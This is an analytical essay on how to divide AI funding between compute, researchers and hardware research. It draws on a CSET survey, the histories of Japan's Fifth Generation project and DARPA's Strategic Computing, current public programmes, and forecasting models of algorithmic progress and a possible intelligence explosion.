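Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked more directly how researchers would spend extra money. They surveyed US researchers in 2022 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy more or better computing power, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

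This does not necessarily contradict the company accounts, in which research and training compute cost far more than staff, because respondents' first priorities don't show how they would divide the money. A respondent who would spend 51% of the new money on people and 49% on chips counts the same as one who would spend it all on people.

University researchers also face different prices. In the survey, 82% of academics used machines owned by their institution, and 46% used only those. A researcher who can use such machines for free will sensibly spend new money on people. A foundation that has to pay for both machines and people should check whether the institution's machines have spare capacity before copying that choice.

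Respondents also put people ahead of compute in other answers. When they rated what had made their most significant project succeed, 90% called specialised knowledge or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

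Counting projects rejected for lack of chips probably understates the shortage, because researchers learn not to propose work they can't run. One respondent would have liked more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

According to CSET, respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more than others about future access, had more often changed their plans for lack of it, and more often chose compute as their top budget priority. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people may choose fields based on how much compute they want to use. For a funder, the best mix therefore depends on the project, and an average over all AI researchers is a poor guide to a grant for training language models.

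### Forecasts for the next decade

CSET also asked how strongly respondents agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade and would drive it over the next. The table shows the share who strongly agreed.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
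| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Respondents rated each factor separately, so the columns add up to more than 200%. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *The AI innovation race*, describes the 59% as the share who thought compute was the primary driver, but a respondent could strongly agree about all five factors.

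Four years later, the forecast for algorithms looks fairly accurate. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of Anthropic's recent gains. The forecast for compute is harder to judge. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fast, which hardly suggests that compute is becoming less important, but some of that compute goes into finding better algorithms. Because CSET listed algorithms and compute as separate factors, respondents could not say that future algorithms would need more compute.

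There are also reasons to doubt these forecasts. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CSET itself warned that self-interest may influence such predictions. Many AI researchers work on algorithms for a living. Researchers had also made a similar prediction in a 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, cited by Gelles and colleagues. Asked what would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, they ranked some algorithmic approaches highest, followed by computing hardware and then data. Ten years later, researchers looking back gave compute the most credit. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but researchers may generally expect ideas to matter more than they later think ideas did.

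### Who answered

Of the complete responses to CSET's survey, 67% came from academia, 29% from industry and 3% from government. The respondents included 143 who worked on natural language processing, the field that includes language models, and robotics and computer vision were well represented. CSET finished collecting answers in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Few of the industry respondents could have been training frontier models. They reported using about as many chip-hours as the academics on their most compute-intensive recent project, though they had spent more money. Chip-hours don't account for chip speed, so industry may still have used more computing power. But DeepSeek-V3's final training run alone took 2.8 million chip-hours, and so few respondents reported more than 500,000 that Gelles and colleagues merged them with the next group down.

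Musser, the survey's lead author at CSET, defended this breadth in The Hill, arguing that policy should serve the whole field and "not just [...] a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable for a government that funds many kinds of AI research. It is less helpful to a funder who wants more capable AI in general, because language models have since become the main route to it. The answers from heavy users matter most to that funder, and CSET had too few to draw strong conclusions.

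The AI Impacts survey reached more people but has a similar gap. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey for the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. AI Impacts also invited only people who had recently published at the chosen venues, so it missed company researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Those researchers have the best information about how much an extra chip or colleague adds to frontier research.

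Prolific's undated *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports a survey that asked practitioners about their biggest bottleneck in AI safety and alignment work. In it, 30% named human feedback, 24% evaluation, 22% gaps in theory, and 15% compute and other resources. The survey is weak evidence that chips no longer constrain other AI work, because Prolific sells human feedback to AI developers and safety work may need less compute than training more capable models.

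### Cash or chips

CSET also asked respondents which resources from the government they would find useful, and let them choose more than one. At the time, Congress was considering a National AI Research Resource to give researchers shared computing power and data.

| Resource | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Grant funding | 325 |
| Compute | 268 |
| Data | 238 |
| Technical staff | 148 |
| Guidelines, standards and frameworks | 124 |

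Compute ranks higher here than in the question about a doubled budget. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers value flexibility, since they can spend a grant on almost anything and use chips for any computation, while a government dataset or technician may not suit their project. Some respondents doubted that a government could keep its machines up to date, and one argued for letting "the users themselves determine what they need".

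Flexible grants are a sensible default when a funder can't tell which input a group lacks, as long as the group can rent chips at a reasonable price. Shared machines make more sense if a public programme can get computing power more cheaply than its users could. But Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users would be the most eager to use extra compute, so offering it to everyone could widen the gap between them and other researchers.

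## Public funding programmes, past and present

Governments have had to divide money between people, software and machines before. In the 1980s Japan spent about $400 million and the United States about $1 billion trying to build intelligent computers, and both paid for new machines as well as the software to run on them.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up a laboratory, ICOT, to run it. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) puts the cost at about 54 billion yen over eleven years, all of it from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to $417 million. Kahaner breaks down the spending by stage, not between hardware and software, with about 15% going to basic technologies, 40%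 to subsystems and 45% to the final prototype.

MITI bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. ICOT wanted one logic language to connect the two halves of the project. Engineers would build parallel machines to run it, and software researchers would write everything in it. The target was a machine with about a thousand processors that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. ICOT started with an existing language, Prolog, but it had no way to express steps that run at the same time, so ICOT designed its own language, KL1, and built hardware specifically for it.

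ICOT came close to building the machine it had planned. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* lists five models, one with 512 processors. Kahaner's figures imply about 0.2 million inferences per second per processor, or roughly 100 million for that machine, which is the bottom of the target range. One theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one.

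Hardly anyone outside the project needed such a machine. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, praised the quality of ICOT's demonstrations but thought other groups had developed similar applications on more traditional computers. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to grow over the long term. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). But the large KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, so MITI paid for two more years of work to adapt them to ordinary Unix computers.

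### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started Strategic Computing in 1983, partly in response to Japan. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These would need vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists). All of that would need faster computers, which would need better chips.

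| Planned spending, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Share of three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 | 16% |
| Technology base (AI software, computers, chips) | 26 | 50 | 83 | 54% |
| Infrastructure (research machines, networks, chip-making services) | 16 | 27 | 36 | 27% |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3% |

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan combines AI software and hardware in one budget line. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, gives the best account of the actual split. In early 1987, the year's budget was $20.7 million for parallel computers and $22.9 million for AI, out of about $102 million for the whole programme. DARPA had hoped to be spending $150 million a year by then, but Congress cut the defence research budget.

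How DARPA made these cuts matters more than the original split. The budget for parallel computers fell from almost $40 million to less than $25 million during 1986. Stephen Squires, who managed it, cut prototype machines by less than 4% and everything else, including general software and programming tools, by 86%. In 1987 he also started a second generation of hardware through a call for proposals intended mainly for software. Six years later, congressional auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware when the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. If machines and software are complements, protecting one at the expense of the other is a poor way to absorb a cut.

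AI funding then fell too. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that AI lacked basic ideas as well as computing power, and that more money would not produce the ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, while he did what he could to support parallel computing.

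The programme delivered several useful parts but not the intelligent machines it had promised. A naval planning system did in 90 minutes what took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. A speech system recognised a thousand words with 95% accuracy but took ten times as long as the speech itself. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Roland and Shiman conclude that a plan can coordinate parts that already exist or are within reach, as in the Apollo programme, but can't schedule inventions.

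### Why general-purpose machines won

Both programmes bought or built computers for a particular style of AI programming. American AI researchers mostly used the language LISP, and several companies sold machines designed to run it. DARPA planned to buy 25 to 40 of these machines a year, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each because the companies made so few. By early 1986 a researcher could buy a general-purpose workstation that ran LISP programs well enough for a third or a quarter of the discounted price of a LISP machine, and DARPA switched almost entirely to buying workstations. One LISP machine maker failed in 1987, and Symbolics, which had sold DARPA 83 machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

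The economics are simple. Ordinary computers have many more buyers, who together pay for faster improvement. As Bibel observed of ICOT's hardware, general-purpose machines can advance so far while a specialised one is in development that they cancel its advantage. If a specialised machine starts with s times the performance per dollar, and general-purpose machines improve by a factor of g each year while it stands still, its lead lasts

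t = ln s / ln g

years. Kahaner reports that the performance of ICOT's own sequential processors quadrupled every three years, which makes g about 1.59. If ordinary computers kept the same pace, a fivefold lead would disappear in three and a half years. At the recent growth rate for AI chips, 1.49 times a year, it would last four. A chip that takes five years to develop must therefore aim for more than seven times the performance per dollar of the chips on sale when the project starts, just to break even on the day it is finished.

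The success of Nvidia's highly specialised AI chips need not contradict this lesson, because Nvidia added matrix instructions to a product that already sold in large numbers, and many kinds of neural network use matrix products. ICOT and the LISP companies specialised in programming languages with far fewer users. DARPA's plan had called for a machine that could perform a trillion operations per second by the end of the 1980s. By 2012, each of the mass-market gaming cards used to train AlexNet could exceed that speed.

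### Training and infrastructure as a defence

Supporters of both programmes argue that the main results were skilled people and shared tools. The New York Times article credits the Fifth Generation with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, while Ishikawa says it employed around 100 young engineers. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) says that it nurtured a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak and stimulated work on parallel Prolog, much of it abroad. Companies lent ICOT most of its staff for limited periods, which should have helped to spread the skills.

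Haridi and Sundström argue in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that ICOT could not maximise both its scientific and its industrial results because it had a fixed deadline and staff on temporary loan.

Much of the praise for ICOT also came from people with a stake in its field. Shapiro (1992), whose work on logic languages had influenced ICOT, attended the final evaluation workshop. He described a "Logic Programming Mafia" whose members stood up one after another to praise the project and urge MITI officials to extend it.

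DARPA estimated in 1988 that the US Strategic Computing programme had helped to produce 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates. By then the programme had spent about $450 million, or roughly $2 million per degree. Training is a real benefit of research that was worth doing for other reasons, but it can't justify the cost by itself, because fellowships would have been much cheaper.

The case for infrastructure is stronger. DARPA's MOSIS service combined chip designs from many researchers on a single silicon wafer to share the manufacturing cost, so a university group could have its own chip made without owning a factory or placing a commercial order. Roland and Shiman rate this among the programme's clearest successes, and note that DARPA kept paying for it because it could not become a commercial business. The service was useful whichever design turned out best, although its standard rules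 favoured some kinds of circuit.

DARPA's plan for its Strategic Computing programme described networks as the most important part of the infrastructure, but Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's research on the early internet, initially kept this work out of the programme. He already had enough money and feared that joining a prominent programme would attract scrutiny from Congress.

### Canada's neural-network researchers

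Canada's support for neural networks looks like the opposite of these programmes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that receives public money, helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004, when most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end, it started a programme, directed by Hinton, that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid largely for meetings and collaboration, while ordinary research grants supported much of the laboratory work. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students built the neural network AlexNet.

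The story shows that a small sum can keep an unpopular field alive, since theory and modest experiments need little equipment. It doesn't prove that small, patient grants work better than large plans, as is often claimed, because it unfairly compares one grant, chosen for its success, with Strategic Computing's entire portfolio. A programme of $500,000 a year for twenty years costs $10 million, so DARPA's billion could have paid for a hundred of them on different subjects. A fair comparison would include all hundred, and nobody has counted how many unpopular fields received similar support and produced nothing.

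The AlexNet breakthrough needed CIFAR's money, but it also needed gaming chips and labelled images, which CIFAR had not planned. A funder that had run the same programme in 1990 might therefore have waited twenty years for the hardware.

Verdicts on such programmes can change over time. In 1985 *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in a leading computing journal, called the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled but "basically sound". An earlier American project, the Whirlwind computer, looked like a failure for years. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), its designers planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 the estimate was almost $3 million. In 1949 the project took up nearly 65% of the Navy research office's mathematics budget, and the Navy planned to cut its funding by more than three-quarters. Whirlwind nevertheless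 became the first general-purpose digital computer to work in real time, and led to magnetic-core memory.

Researchers also can't measure what Japan's Fifth Generation project changed, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. The American lead over Japan in AI grew during those years, but Roland and Shiman credit many other programmes and companies as well. Two or three cases that differ in country, period and technical approach can suggest how a programme might fail, but they can't show what share of a budget should go to hardware.

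### Current programmes

Today's programmes make different assumptions about which input is scarce.

| Programme | Money | Input assumed to be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years (proposed) | Computing power and data for academics |
| US CHIPS Act research funds | $11 billion (authorised in 2022) | Domestic knowledge of how to make advanced chips |
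| UK Scaling Compute | about £42 million | Cheap AI hardware |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund (planned) | Very large computing clusters in Europe |

A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion for the National AI Research Resource in January 2023. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later with ten other agencies and with companies and nonprofits. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. By the end of 2025 Congress had not funded the full proposal, though the foundation had offered up to $35 million for a permanent operating centre. The programme makes sense if academics have good ideas that they lack the computing to test. It helps less where a group lacks staff, and half the researchers in CSET's survey named staff as their first spending priority.

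US chip research has more money but a less certain future. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit created to run the main research centre. That December it agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a company developing lasers for chip manufacturing, in return for shares. A stake in one company can earn the government a profit, but it does less than an open research centre to spread knowledge among firms. The Act also aims to secure the domestic chip supply, so its budget doesn't directly measure how much hardware research is worth to AI.

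Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Scaling Compute in 2024 to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than a thousand. It supports about a dozen teams, some working on chips that calculate inside their memory or exploit random electrical noise. The ambitious target fits the history of specialised machines. Conventional chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year would take about 17 years to erase a thousandfold lead, compared with less than six for a tenfold one. A team that achieved only a tenfold reduction might still have a product worth selling if it did so quickly and the hardware could run existing software.

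The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025. Each site would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and private investors would provide much of the money. By June, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. The plan buys computing capacity and does little to improve chips, so the equipment will lose much of its value within a few years. It could still help European developers if they can't rent enough capacity elsewhere, or if governments want the machines to be subject to European law.

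### Where public money can still add something

Public programmes are small compared with corporate spending. In the late 1980s an IBM official told Schwartz that the company spent $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, about ten times Strategic Computing's annual budget. The proposed National AI Research Resource would cost about $430 million a year. At its rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend the resource's whole six-year budget in 24 days, and the equivalent of ARIA's programme in half a day. The $11 billion for chip research, spread over several years, is less than Nvidia spent on research and development in its 2025 financial year.

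A public cluster can add little to the total amount of AI training, and a public grant for a slightly better training method probably duplicates work that companies already do. Public money is more useful for the slow, unpopular or easily copied research that companies have little reason to fund. It can pay for academics to test published ideas at scales where companies keep their results private, or for a shared manufacturing service like MOSIS for experimental chips.

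Governments can also help new hardware by buying it. The National Research Council describes how IBM built its 701 computer in the early 1950s partly because two nuclear weapons laboratories had each promised to buy at least one. In 1955 one of those laboratories commissioned a supercomputer whose specification forced bidders to replace vacuum tubes with transistors. Both laboratories had real calculations to run, so the machines had to be useful. A government could make a similar offer for AI chips by promising to buy a fixed amount of computing from the first new design that runs a current model at, say, a tenth of today's cost. It would pay nothing if every design failed, although small firms would still need grants to build their first prototypes.

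## Forecasting models that vary the mix of inputs

The choice between funding computing power and funding research also depends on how these inputs affect one another over several years. Forecasting models express these effects as equations, so a forecaster can slow the growth of one input and calculate what happens to the others.

### From spending to effective compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* divides AI spending into chip purchases, hardware research and software research. It applies Jones's equation for idea production to each kind of research:

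growth rate of H = θ_H · H^(−β_H) · I_H^λ_H

growth rate of S = θ_S · S^(−β_S) · I_S^λ_S

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of chips performs, S is the efficiency of algorithms, and I_H and I_S are annual research spending. These are the model's default values for the start of 2025:

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per year | 1.32× | 2.0× |
| Research spending per year | $100 billion | $5 billion |
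| λ (effect of more spending) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β (how fast progress gets harder) | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Highest possible efficiency, relative to 2025 | 100,000× | 10,000× |

The exponent of 0.4 quoted earlier applies to research labour. GATE assumes that 1% more money adds about 0.35% more labour, which reduces the exponent on money to 0.14. Doubling a research budget therefore speeds up that year's progress by only 10%.

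The values of β are very different for hardware and software. Ignoring the ceilings, hardware research spending has to grow by 16% a year to keep chips improving at the 2025 rate. Software research spending would have to grow fivefold every year to keep doubling algorithmic efficiency.

Both growth rates also shrink as efficiency approaches its ceiling. The software ceiling is mostly guesswork, and users can set it anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the 2025 level.

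The remaining equations track the stock of installed computing power, Q, and effective compute, C:

change in Q per year = (spending on new chips) · H − 0.3 · Q

C = Q · S

Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already installed, whereas people must buy new chips to benefit from better hardware.

Suppose spending on all three inputs starts at GATE's defaults ($200 billion a year for chips) and grows by 50% a year, and the installed stock starts out equal to one year's purchases. The table shows the result after five years if one kind of spending stays flat instead. The calculation leaves out GATE's extra costs for rapid expansion.

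| Spending held flat | Growth in effective compute | Loss | Money saved over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 320× | | |
| Chip purchases | 70× | 78% | $2.3 trillion |
| Hardware research | 284× | 11% | $1.1 trillion |
| Software research | 261× | 18% | $56 billion |

Holding chip purchases flat causes by far the largest loss, but it also saves the most money. When losses are measured on a logarithmic scale, software research contributes about five times as much per dollar as chip purchases and 35 times as much as hardware research.

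This ranking depends heavily on the $5 billion figure. Epoch AI got it by assuming 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, which leaves out the cost of the chips they use for experiments. If software research cost more than about $27 billion a year at the start, buying chips would be the better investment. Anthropic's research and training compute alone probably cost close to that, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026.

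Hardware research also looks worse over five years than over fifteen, because its benefits build up as buyers replace old chips. On the other hand, research in GATE improves chips immediately, whereas the normal delay is three to five years.

GATE then converts effective compute into the share of work that AI can do. AI automates no additional tasks until the effective compute used in training reaches a threshold. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same number of additional tasks. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

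Because GATE measures research only in money, it doesn't show how much AI speeds up AI research itself. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

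### A past forecast of algorithmic gains

Any such model depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and forecasters have disagreed about it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) expected algorithms to gain 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's range was 0.35 to 0.75. Over five years, the superforecasters' range compounds to a gain of 3 to 10 times, and Epoch AI's to 56 to 5,600 times.

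*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Tadepalli from October 2026, collects four measurements that can be set against these forecasts.

| | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.09–0.2 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch AI | 0.35–0.75 | 2.2–5.6 |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 0.51 | 3.2 |
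| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Language-model innovations that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 0.04 | 1.1 |

Three of the four figures fall within Epoch AI's range, but this is a weaker test than it seems. The studies of language models and image classifiers mostly cover years before the tournament, and researchers at Epoch AI worked on both studies. The figure for running models comes from later years, but it measures the cost of using models, not training them. That figure's 90% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.83 barely overlaps the superforecasters' range.

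*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses later models, and estimates that training efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. The slowest of the broader estimates, Patel and Han's 1.9-fold yearly gain in small models (0.28 orders of magnitude), still exceeds the superforecasters' forecast, and Epoch AI's was clearly closer.

The only measurement below the superforecasters' range comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and it counts only the gains that don't depend on scale. If they are right that most algorithmic gains grew with training compute, algorithms may have improved quickly only because developers kept buying more computing power.

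### Whether algorithms can improve on fixed compute

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that run them and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. If this is possible, a developer could at some point stop buying chips and keep improving its AI systems. Otherwise, algorithm research will eventually need more chips too.

The argument against sustained progress on fixed compute is that researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. AI systems could design the experiments better and waste less chip time, but only up to a point. After that, each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last, so progress slows however many automated researchers there are.

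Economists can express this limit with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, where σ measures how easily labour replaces compute. Forethought reports that estimates of σ from other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on compute and labour, those values limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed.

The main objection is that the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold in those studies, while an intelligence explosion might multiply research labour by 100,000. The next table applies the same CES function to both cases, with compute fixed.

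| σ | Speed with twice the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 316 | no limit |

A researcher who could observe only a doubling of labour would have to distinguish an output of 1.40 from one of 1.41 to tell whether progress has a ceiling. No economic data are that precise, and the CES curve might not hold over such a wide range.

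Neither the data from manufacturing nor the conflicting estimates from AI companies are enough to show whether the ceiling is high.

Forethought gives two more reasons to expect a high ceiling. First, past studies measured the effect of more workers, not more intelligent ones. When eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if every researcher were as good as the best in the company, their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. Second, better algorithms let experiments run with less compute, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. A sceptic can reply that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments.

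Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### The constant-compute model

Even if compute doesn't impose a hard ceiling, progress may slow because ideas get harder to find. A simple model compares the two effects. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, A. Jones's equation becomes

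growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

With GATE's values for research labour, 0.4 for λ and 1.25 for r, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. If λ is again 0.4, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, a 1,000-fold gain takes about four years with GATE's values and six and a half with the chess estimate. The two paths would be hard to tell apart in the first year.

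Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson points out that this overstates r when innovations depend on scale. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, mixture-of-experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If developers discover mixture-of-experts and then scale up, historical data will show a large gain that couldn't have happened with fixed compute.

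Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress over months, not decades. In the earlier example, where a year's efficiency gain is 3 or 2.5 depending on the scale of measurement, r would fall by about 17%.

Counting only the innovations that help equally at every scale would lower r much further, to about 0.1, but this would overcorrect, because a developer that already has enough compute for 10²⁵ operations gets the full fourfold benefit as soon as it discovers mixture-of-experts. Holding compute fixed removes only the part of the gain that would have come from scaling up afterwards.

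### Efficiency and capability

Both the CES function and the constant-compute model assume that many weak researchers can replace one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption. It divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

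If L is human research labour, X is the labour that AI supplies, and α is the share of tasks AI can do, total research output can't exceed either of these limits:

L + X and L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the paper sets it at 0.61. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the people doing the other 10% would limit output to 366 times the human-only level. But if chips supply only nine units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, output can't exceed ten times that level. More capable AI would then spread the same chips over more tasks without adding labour.

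An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate ratio for each:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

The efficiency ratio, r_E, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, which is based mainly on staff numbers at leading laboratories. In natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and research labour by 0.86, so r_E is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

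The calculation of the capability ratio, r_C, starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives a growth rate g_h of 1.93. The factor s is the share of that growth credited to algorithms, 46%. The factor k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Its value of 1.31 implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting r_C is 3.45, well above 1.

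Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
| Neither grows fast enough | 7% |

The result depends largely on how fast efficiency grows. Learning the true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for the growth of research labour and 2% or less for each of the other inputs. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did.

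The 49% depends on the chosen ranges, so, as the paper warns, it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the central issue in the bottleneck argument, and including it could change the answer. If research compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's model, and has grown fourfold a year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's compute spending, then the logarithm of research inputs has grown by 1.10 a year instead of 0.86. That lowers r_E to 0.84 if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and to 0.46 if they don't.

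With these weights, algorithms would keep improving on fixed compute, but more and more slowly. A funder who wants algorithmic progress to continue for years should therefore plan to buy more compute for experiments, unless better data show that efficiency is growing much faster than 0.92 a year.

### Hardware-led and algorithm-led routes

A developer can pursue much more capable systems mainly by adding and improving chips, or mainly by finding better algorithms. Better algorithms can produce results sooner because a new training method works on existing chips. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to data on 635 projects cited in *GATE*, and hardware research takes even longer.

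In GATE, chips also cost more per unit when the whole economy tries to increase its stock faster. At the default settings, adding 10% to the installed stock in a year costs 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and doubling it costs 10 times (before replacing worn-out chips). Costs probably do rise when everyone expands at once, but these settings look too steep. Installed AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which in GATE would mean paying about 21 times the normal price, yet buyers got more performance per dollar over that period.

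Progress from hardware is easier to predict than progress from algorithms and architectures. A developer can estimate the price of chips two years ahead from a fairly steady trend, then use scaling laws to predict the loss of a larger model. Nobody can predict when the next advance like the Transformer will come, and measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of more than ten.

Rivals can copy an algorithm more easily than a data centre. They can read a published paper, hire someone who worked on the method, or train on the leading model's output. The leader therefore can't easily stop even a rival with much less computing power from matching its current performance. The table shows how long a rival takes to do so, assuming its computing power stays constant.

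| Yearly fall in compute needed | Rival with a tenth of the leader's compute | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median for catch-up) | 10 months | 20 months |

A leader with ten times as many chips as its rivals still has that advantage after everyone has adopted the same algorithms. Even if the leader stopped buying chips, a rival whose stock grew 3.3-fold a year would need 23 months to catch up. Most leaders keep buying, so the advantage lasts longer. Secrecy can protect an algorithm for a while, but it gives little protection if rivals discover the same idea independently.

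Regulators can see large hardware projects more easily than algorithmic improvements. A data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, power and many thousands of chips, while an improvement in training can consist of a few lines of code. Still, finding that improvement may require a large data centre for experiments. Outsiders can then see that an algorithm-led developer has computing power, but they can't tell how it uses it.

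### Compute thresholds

Some laws use the training compute of a single model to decide which developers must follow extra safety rules. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

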